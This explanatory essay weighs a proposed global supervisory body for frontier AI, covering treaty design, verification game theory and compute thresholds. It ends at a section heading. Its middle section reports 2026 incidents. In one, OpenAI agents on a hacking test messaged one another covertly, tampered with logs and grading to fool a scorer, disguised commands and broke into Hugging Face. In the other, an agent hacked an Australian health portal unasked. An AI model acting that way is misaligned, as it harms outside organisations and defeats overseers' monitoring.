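# A global supervisory body for advanced AI and robots, and the problem of keeping it politically independent

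## What a global supervisory body would be

A global supervisory body would be an international organisation with standing authority to set rules for certain AI systems or robots and to check whether people follow them. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission asked UN member states to consider founding something close to this, a new international body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided, above which extra rules apply. The President of Finland published the request, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and launched it jointly with the prime minister of Norway. The call is not binding, and its signatories neither set any thresholds nor founded an agency,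 according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large quantities of text, images or other data, rather than following steps a programmer wrote out. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Computer Weekly reported that 28 governments and the European Union, meeting at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A single model may draft a contract, write and run software, and look for security holes in other people's software. People in almost any country can use it over the internet. The models that count as frontier change over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that the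 frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically with some degree of autonomy. Self-driving cars, warehouse vehicles that find their own way and drones that choose their own targets are all robots. A frontier model can control a robot, but many robots run on far simpler software, and a frontier model can break into a computer network without using a robot. The September call concerns models only. United Nations officials have also discussed models and robots together, as suggested by the title of *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

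### How states build an international organisation

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the IAEA was a frequent model, though most of the writers who discussed it also stressed its limits. For example, software is harder to track than uranium, and private companies play a far larger part in AI than they did in early nuclear research. Whether or not the IAEA is a good model for AI, its founding treaty is a useful example because it contains nearly all the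 parts that international organisations have in common.

That treaty is the IAEA Statute, which states could sign from 26 October 1956. To become a member, a state that signed also had to ratify the Statute through its own constitutional process. The Statute took effect only once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The drafters thus ruled out an agency made up entirely of states with little nuclear technology to inspect. Anyone drafting an AI treaty would also have to decide which states' ratification to require.

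All members of the IAEA sit in its General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each state one vote. The Conference admits new members, approves the budget, and can suspend a state that persistently violates the rules. It is too large to run the agency from week to week, so a smaller Board of Governors makes the main decisions between conferences. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", along with the most advanced member in any of eight world regions that the ten leave out. The Conference then elects 22 more, taking geography into account. Most Board decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds, and no state has a veto. If states copied this formula for AI, the United States and China could expect to sit on the board year after year.

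The permanent staff, or secretariat, drafts standards and sends out inspectors. The Director General leads the secretariat under the Board's control. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval.

Members pay for most of this through assessed contributions, fees that each state owes under an agreed scale. At the IAEA the Conference fixes the scale, following the principles the United Nations uses for its budget, and the fees cover inspections as well as salaries and meetings. A member whose debts reach two years' worth of contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. States may also give money voluntarily. Under the IAEA Statute such gifts go into a general fund, and the Board decides how to spend it with the Conference's approval. In many organisations, however, donors earmark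 their contributions for purposes they choose, which gives them a say in what the secretariat works on.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and joining the IAEA does not by itself open a state's nuclear sites to inspection. Inspectors may enter where the agency is assisting a project, or where the states concerned have asked it to apply safeguards, the agency's term for its checks against military use. Most states have since agreed to such checks. The United Nations advisory body on AI, a group of experts that reported in 2024, counted 182 that had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. Members can also leave by written notice. The agency's Statute departs from the principle of consent in one respect, because an amendment that two-thirds of the members accept takes effect for the rest as well, though a state that objects can withdraw.

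The United States and China did not sign the September call, so a body founded only by the call's signatories would have no legal authority over developers in either country. It might still have some leverage. Ho and colleagues suggested that member states could refuse to import AI from countries that the body had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

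Companies do not join such treaties, so an international rule usually applies to them through national law. A state promises the other members that it will impose the rule, then imposes it on the companies within its territory. A supervisor could therefore find that a company had broken a safety rule or, as a separate finding, that its government had failed to enact or enforce one.

### Five functions, from advice to penalties

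Two organisations with the same organs can have very different powers. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international institutions might perform for AI, but some, such as spreading access to the technology, have little to do with supervision. The functions relevant to a supervisor fall into five groups, in rising order of power.

1. Assessing the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for the climate. For one assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on some 14,000 papers. The panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it.
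2. Setting standards. ICAO does this for civil aviation. A state that departs from an ICAO standard has to notify the organisation of the difference, so the pressure to conform comes largely from the other states that can see who has deviated.
3. Verifying compliance, the IAEA's best-known task. Where safeguards apply, its inspectors have a right of access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. Officials of the inspected state may accompany them but may not delay them.
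4. Licensing development, so that nobody may build or run a system without permission. The familiar example is national: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licence a company needs before it can operate a commercial reactor in the United States. The IAEA has a narrow counterpart, since it examines and approves the design of facilities in projects that it assists.
5. Enforcing by penalty. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that all UN members must apply.

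The same body seldom performs both the third and fifth functions. When IAEA inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the Conference can suspend the state's membership rights. Those measures hurt a state that depends on the agency's help. The agency relies on the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes, to act against a state that doesn't.

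An international body's practical force can also differ from its legal authority. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has no founding treaty. Its members review one another's laws, and a poor review damages a country's reputation. The United Nations advisory body considered this a useful template for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does rest on a treaty, but it can only recommend technical standards, not compel anyone to adopt them, as the legal scholar Jianyun Huang noted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). The standards acquire force when governments write them into national regulations.

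The September call is modest when measured against the five functions. Its signatories asked for standards and for an institution to "enable" verification, which could mean sending its own inspectors or only supplying methods and a meeting place for governments that do the checking themselves. Convening states at a threshold is diplomacy, because those states still make every decision. The signatories did not ask for licences or penalties.

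Other proposals differ in how much authority they would give the body. About 400 scientists asked in October 2026 for a body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and would set international limits on AI research and development itself. Two people who both want "an IAEA for AI" may therefore disagree about nearly everything that matters to a government deciding whether to join. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. That gives advocates a reason to begin with the weaker functions, but it is unclear whether states would ever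 move on to the stronger ones.

### Panels, forums, treaties and laboratories

A supervisory body both sets rules and checks compliance with them. Several proposed institutions with similar names do only one of these things, or neither.

A scientific panel can advise but not supervise. According to the technology site The Stack, the United Nations has had one for AI since February 2026, with 40 experts who supply governments with evidence. They can conclude that a class of models is dangerous, but a government or company that disagrees does not have to respond. A forum does not even have to reach a conclusion. The UN General Assembly created one, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside the panel, and the Bangladeshi news agency UNB described it as a platform on which governments and others share ideas. Both can make it easier to set up a supervisor later, because states are more likely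 to accept a rule about a danger they already agree exists.

A treaty can impose strict rules and checks without any organisation to administer them. The parties to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the strategic arms treaties known as START were themselves responsible for verification, and each accepted procedures that gave the other reasonable assurance of compliance. This works for two parties that both have large intelligence services, but it suits a group of a hundred states badly, because most of them could not check anything and would have to take a rival's word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites these treaties as precedents but adds two permanent bodies, a technical body to maintain the limits and an executive council above it. The council would initially have two members, the United States and China.

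A joint research laboratory resembles a supervisor most closely in its formal structure, but it does not supervise anyone. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a founding convention, a council of member states that settles its budget and programme, a committee of scientists that evaluates experiments, and contributions tied to national income. The models that Ho and colleagues described include an "AI Safety Project", which would do research in this manner, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them. They kept both separate from the governance organisation that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A practical reason for this separation is that an organisation that both builds and inspects frontier models would sooner or later have to judge its own work. The founders of the IAEA accepted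 a milder version of this difficulty when they gave one agency the job of both spreading nuclear technology and guarding against its misuse. They also made its inspectors responsible for examining the agency's own operations.

### What "top-level" would add

AI already falls within the remit of several specialised bodies, including ICAO for aircraft, the International Maritime Organization for ships and the ITU for telecommunications. A top-level supervisor would either have authority over these bodies or coordinate among them. Suppose an airline wants a frontier model to fly its planes, and the AI supervisor considers the model safe but ICAO's experts do not. A supervisor with authority over ICAO could settle the dispute by instructing it. A coordinating supervisor could call a meeting, propose a division of labour and draft a common standard, but the two sides might still disagree.

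Authority over other international bodies would be very hard to obtain because treaties bind only their parties. ICAO has its own founding treaty, members and governing council, so a new organisation could not give it orders unless ICAO's members agreed to take them. States did not attempt this even in the nuclear field. The IAEA reports to the General Assembly and sets safety standards in consultation with the UN's specialised agencies, but it has no authority over those agencies.

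The United Nations advisory body proposed something much lighter, a small AI office within the UN Secretariat that would act as "glue" between existing efforts. Several scholars in Hatz's review expected AI governance to become a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. A top-level body in the strong sense would instead sit above the other institutions.

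Informed people disagree about whether the world needs such a body. The advisory body reported in 2024 that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, though its members acknowledged that more serious risks could change that assessment. In October 2026, days before the scientists published their letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.

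The body's scope would depend on which AI systems count as advanced, which will change as the technology improves, and on whether it also covers robots. A treaty clause cannot guarantee the body's independence, as the IAEA Statute shows. The Statute bars the agency's staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency, and every member undertakes not to try to influence them. But the same members choose the Director General, sit on the Board that controls the office, and fund the agency.

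## The argument for a single global supervisor, premise by premise

The argument for one top-level supervisory body has five premises:

1. AI systems above some level of capability can do severe harm across borders.
2. No state or company can contain that harm alone.
3. Joint supervision would reduce it.
4. One top-level body would supervise better than several bodies.
5. The supervisor would not itself be a worse danger.

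Doubts about the individual premises compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give all five together only about a 33% chance. Two people can therefore agree entirely about the danger of AI and still disagree about the supervisory body.

### Severe harm across borders

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, running commands and using other software. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

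OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the isolation failed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

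The test's developers had mistakenly included tasks that nobody could complete, because the specified flaw did not let anyone in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. All the agents fetched software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of others there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began leaving messages by creating folders in the store's cache. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

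The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. They held back because they believed the automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check. Hundreds of agents tried to defeat it anyway. One coordinated the work and handed out assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. They tried to replace the target programs, alter the logs and tamper with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects and seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part.

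OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the way the company processed data, then moved through its internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and dated the attack to 9–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues put the start at 11 July. OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were hacking anyone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot" and confirmed that roughly 700 agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents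 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigation has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, excluding a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and it could redact anything that was not already public. Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and said these agents were often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, since in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents recorded in them had disguised at least one of the commands they ran. The outline of events is secure because OpenAI accepts it, but many of the finer numbers are estimates.

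The incident is weak evidence for the premise. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the incident was not an attack on a foreign state, and Scientific American noted that the disclosed damage was limited.

A less dramatic incident in Australia did cross a border. On 18 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the Australian government at an inbox for public tips, where nobody read the message until the next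 afternoon. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. The Australian government had not detected the intrusion itself.

These cases show that agents can break into outside organisations, including one belonging to a foreign government, without being told to. They do not show severe harm, so an advocate has to extrapolate. The agents did their damage as a by-product of trying to pass a test or look up an answer, and a person who wanted to cause harm could point similar agents at a hospital or a power grid. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that AI could also help terrorists make biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs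 warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

Such extrapolation can go too far. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, warned against "threat inflation", meaning concern that exceeds what a disinterested analysis would support. His study predates the 2026 incidents, which make the general worry harder to dismiss, but a break-in at a statistics portal is weak evidence of how well agents would do against a defended power grid. The premise is plausible enough to plan for, though nobody has demonstrated it at the scale that "severe" suggests.

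### Containing the harm alone

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against the second premise, because a private company fought it off. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, reports that co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council the company had defended itself with AI. If defenders have models as good as the attackers', they may be able to contain a good deal of harm without any supervisor. Defending with AI works less well when victims do not notice the attack, as Australia did not, and it would not work at all against a biological weapon.

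Harm can also be contained at its source. Australia plans to try this from a distance, with a national regulator and binding standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to control security throughout a model's development and report misbehaviour rapidly, or face fines, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia's leverage is access to its market, which may be enough to move OpenAI, which does business there, but would not move a developer with no Australian customers. Australian officials also have no right to enter a laboratory in California. The agent that breached the Medicare portal was an internal one without a public model's usual safeguards, so a regulator that tested only the products on sale in Australia would have missed it.

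The United States could have imposed rules on OpenAI before any of this happened, and China could do the same to its own developers. Together, they could restrain most of the important companies. The usual explanation for their reluctance is that each fears falling behind the other, and a simple game-theory model makes this explanation precise.

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The payoffs here are invented. If both restrain their developers, each gets 3, because both avoid accidents. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gains a decisive lead worth 4 and its rival gets nothing.

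| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), so game theorists say that racing dominates. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. A promise to restrain changes nothing if neither state can tell whether the other is keeping it.

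Now add verification. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch a state that has promised restraint and is secretly racing. Assume they catch it early enough for the other state to start racing too, so that both end up with 1. A cheat then expects 4 with probability 1 − *p* and 1 with probability *p*, which comes to 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the promise is worth 3. Honesty pays when 3 is greater than 4 − 3*p*, which is to say when *p* is greater than one third. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the expected payoffs become:

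| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Restraint by both states is now stable, because a state that breaks away drops from 3 to 2.5. But a race is also stable, because a state that stops racing while its rival continues drops from 1 to 0.5. With these numbers, A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. Verification makes an agreement possible but does not produce one by itself. The states still need a way to commit together, such as a treaty that takes effect only once both have ratified it.

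The required rate of detection rises with the value of sole leadership. If sole leadership were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats. In the original game, a fine worth 2 would lower the required rate from a third to a fifth, so a body that can punish may be able to rely on weaker inspection.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejects the idea that anyone is trapped in the AI race. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), he said the race "is not a law of nature" and results from the companies' choices. The companies say they would slow down if they could. Bengio thinks they can, but he advised governments not to count on it.

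The game is compatible with most of this. It shows what a self-interested player will choose given certain payoffs, but players can be mistaken about their payoffs. Bengio also called AI competition a race in which everyone loses. Suppose he is right that even the winner would probably lose control of its systems, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Restraint then becomes the best response to restraint, even without inspectors. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore partly replace verification. But a government that thinks the danger is small, or expects to win, may value the race more than shared restraint, and no inspection scheme would then persuade it to join. President Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and rejected any global scheme to control AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security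 risks*.

Bengio's point applies most strongly to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete under a single government, which could order both to slow down and check that they had. The second premise is strongest for rival states, because no government has that power over them.

### Whether joint supervision would help

Thierer, an analyst at the US think tank R Street, argued that global control of AI would be both unworkable and unwise. He thought it unworkable because many nations would never give up AI capabilities that their adversaries were developing. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, R Street's summary of his study, says that no major power is going to "preemptively tie its hands". He thought it unwise because regulation has drawbacks that its advocates tend to overlook. If developers had to show that a system was harmless before releasing it,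 the public would lose useful products and pay higher prices, and engineers would lose the chance to learn by trial and error. He gave nuclear power and advanced aviation as fields where regulation had already had these effects. Attempts at global control might also restrict liberties or raise the risk of war.

Thierer accepted that treaties could help with some malicious uses of AI and robots. He wanted governments to rely on constant communication, informal norms and a patchwork of professional and international bodies, while the United States kept pace with its adversaries' technology.

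Thierer's argument that control is unworkable applies to the situation in the first table above. It has less force in the second, where both states commit together and can check on each other, so neither has to restrict itself first. The disagreement then depends on whether inspectors could catch cheating often enough, a technical question that a general distrust of regulators cannot settle. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to Thierer's argument about the drawbacks of control. Delangue said the company had turned to a Chinese model for help in its defence because comparable American tools carried more restrictions. Uniform global restrictions might have left the company with nothing suitable to use.

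Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall both served on the UN advisory body on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they proposed an agency that would escape many of Thierer's objections. They were replying to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had called for a US-led forum without mentioning the UN. Their agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their own regulators, and give states a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not be a world government or license every model. It could begin as a coalition of willing states. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but Chesterman and Hall did not want to let them delay the start.

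An agency like this would do little to stifle innovation, and no major power would have to give anything up, but it would also prevent less. The Australian breach gives a rough idea of how much it could achieve. Australia heard about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI learned of it only in August, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, so a strict duty to report would have shortened the delay by about a month. The rest of the delay arose because OpenAI had not noticed what its own agent was doing. Only a rule about how companies monitor their agents would have helped with that, and the proposed agency could recommend such a rule but not enforce it.

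A warning that comes a month earlier is still useful, and it may be easy to get. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, which they now choose whether to disclose. The United States and China have discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, which would not involve a new agency.

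Bengio asked for much more. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and nuclear plants, requiring developers to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. A licensing authority could have refused to let OpenAI run its agents until someone had tested the barriers between them. It would also bring most of the drawbacks that Thierer described. The mild form of joint supervision would probably bring a modest benefit with small drawbacks. The stronger form might bring a large benefit, but that depends on inspectors being competent enough to find faults that the developer has missed.

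### One body or several

States could supervise AI jointly through one organisation or many. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and security institutions and found two clear advantages in a central body. It has more political influence, so it can stand up to other powerful institutions, as scattered environmental treaties have struggled to do against world trade rules. It also saves effort, since a small state can send competent delegates to one organisation, whereas a dozen forums would favour states with large diplomatic services.

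They also found two disadvantages. First, central bodies are slow and can be brittle. The first round of postwar trade talks, in 1947, took months, while the round that began in 1986, with more than a hundred parties, took over seven years. If a single body is badly designed or comes under the influence of one interest, no other body is ready to replace it. Second, a central body has to choose between broad membership and demanding rules, since demanding rules drive states away and rules that every state can accept tend to be weak. Negotiators kept legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement light partly so that the United States could join.

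Cihon, Maas and Kemp were less sure about "forum shopping", in which a state or company uses whichever institution suits it best. This can let the powerful avoid strict rules, but it can also let weaker states bypass a forum that ignores them. They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation.

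Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued for several bodies in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Like several of the scholars in Hatz's review, they expected a regime complex. They argued that AI has too many uses, and governments want too many different things from it, for a single institution to cover them all. Sharing the benefits of AI with poor countries requires a broad membership and a development budget, whereas a body that limits its military use needs to be a small group of powerful states that can keep secrets. In their view, governments would do better to divide the work than to wait for one organisation that can do everything.

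Chesterman and Hall see more harm in fragmentation. The European Union, the United States, China and others are moving in different directions while the same companies and models operate in all of them. Most states cannot regulate frontier AI themselves and will end up importing rules they had no part in writing.

Much of the dispute goes away once one asks which tasks need a single global body. Setting capability thresholds does, because if two bodies set different thresholds, developers will prefer to work under the laxer one. An incident register also benefits from being complete, because a fault that appears once in each of five countries may look trivial in five separate registers. Safety rules for aircraft or medical devices have no such need, and the bodies that already write them know more about aircraft and medicine than a new AI agency would. This supports a single body with a narrow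 remit over frontier models, but gives little support to one with authority over every other institution that deals with AI.

### Could the supervisor be the greater danger?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most ambitious argument for strong global institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would have wanted to use one, and cities would not have survived.

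Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate. Leaving it would take extremely effective policing, effective global governance, or both. He described one form of this policing in which everybody wears a device that films them continuously, and he acknowledged that such a system could make tyranny easier. He treated the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to feel confident that it was false.

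The economist Bryan Caplan considers tyranny the more serious risk. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argued that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last partly because later leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, believed in the system less than its founders had. Another reason was that freer and richer countries showed people under totalitarian rule that life could be different. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes might provide the excuse for creating a world government.

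Caplan admitted that his numbers are guesses, but the mechanism behind them matters for the supervisor's design. He feared the disappearance of independent states. An organisation like the IAEA leaves its members with their own armies, laws and elections, and any of them can withdraw. Neither the IAEA nor the agency that Chesterman and Hall proposed moves the world noticeably closer to a single government, but Bostrom's filming device would.

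The two arguments come closer to conflict if dangerous capabilities spread. As long as only a few companies can build frontier models, a supervisor can watch those companies and leave everyone else alone. But Ho and colleagues observed that frontier models do not stay scarce for long. If a model that people can run at home could do severe harm, inspecting companies would no longer be enough, and the supervisor would come under pressure to monitor individuals. Bostrom's reasons for surveillance and Caplan's reasons for fearing it would then both apply in full. A founding treaty could limit the body to supervising developers above a certain size, so that members would have to consent again before it could supervise private users.

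Having no supervisor carries the same kind of danger. Bengio listed concentration of power, misuse and loss of control as three global threats from AI. Altman told the Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. A state or company that won the AI race might acquire more power than any international agency has ever had. A cautious reader of Caplan could therefore support a limited supervisor as a way to preserve many independent states.

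### What coordination needs and what a supervisor needs

Justifying coordination requires much less than the full argument. A government that accepts that AI incidents cross borders, and that it cannot see inside foreign laboratories, already has reason to share incident reports, agree on tests and keep an emergency line open to its rivals. The Australian case is enough to justify these measures, because they need to help only a little. They are inexpensive, and a state can abandon them if they fail.

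A supervisor with the power to inspect, license or punish needs stronger versions of the first three premises. The harm must be severe, which is still an extrapolation. Rival states must be unable to restrain themselves without outside checks, which is likely if they value the lead as the game assumes. The checks must catch enough cheating to change what states do, which nobody has yet shown for AI. The supervisor also needs the fifth premise, which is easy to defend for a body that watches a few large developers but much harder for one that watches everybody.

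Only those who want a single body at the top need the fourth premise. Someone who rejects it can still favour a strict inspectorate for frontier models, with other organisations responsible for aircraft, weapons and medicine.

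## Which AI systems would be supervised

A supervisor of frontier models needs a rule for deciding which models count as frontier, preferably one that developers can apply before they spend money on training. Governments and treaty drafters have tried two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold applies extra rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do. Both were designed for models, and robots need different criteria because a heavy machine can injure someone even if its software is very simple.

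### Counting operations

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Language models learn from tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. That gives a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

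For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times larger. This model is therefore above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold that several US states have adopted. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size. Austria's regulator put it at roughly 3.8 × 10^25, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

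The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula and a second method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The example model would take about 84 days to train on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. The two methods use different records, so an inspector could check one against the other. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not move this model across either line.

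The main advantage of counting training operations is that developers can usually tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, because they have to reserve chips long before they know what the model will be able to do. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed its threshold.

### The lines in force and the lines proposed

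The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to such a model for testing, fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover, or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

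California's frontier AI law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three set the threshold at 10^26 training operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

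None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training a model, but two treaty drafts go further. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and national regulation of those above 10^21. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set the same ceiling but require approval and monitoring from 10^22.

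| Rule | Line (operations) | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, in force | 10^23 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, in force | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, in force | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Much the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours instead of 15 days |
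| Illinois, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Much the same, with frameworks and yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 | Regulation and proof of safeguards |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban |
| 2025 draft agreement | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| 2025 draft agreement | 10^24 | Ban |

The 400-billion-parameter model would have extra duties in Europe and none under the three state laws, and its training would use 36 times the computation allowed by both treaty drafts. The thresholds differ because they serve different purposes. The state laws make the largest developers disclose what they are doing. The 2025 draft is meant to stop training before it produces something dangerous, and its drafters set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce such a system. They acknowledged that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at roughly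 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, were already above it.

### How the count misleads

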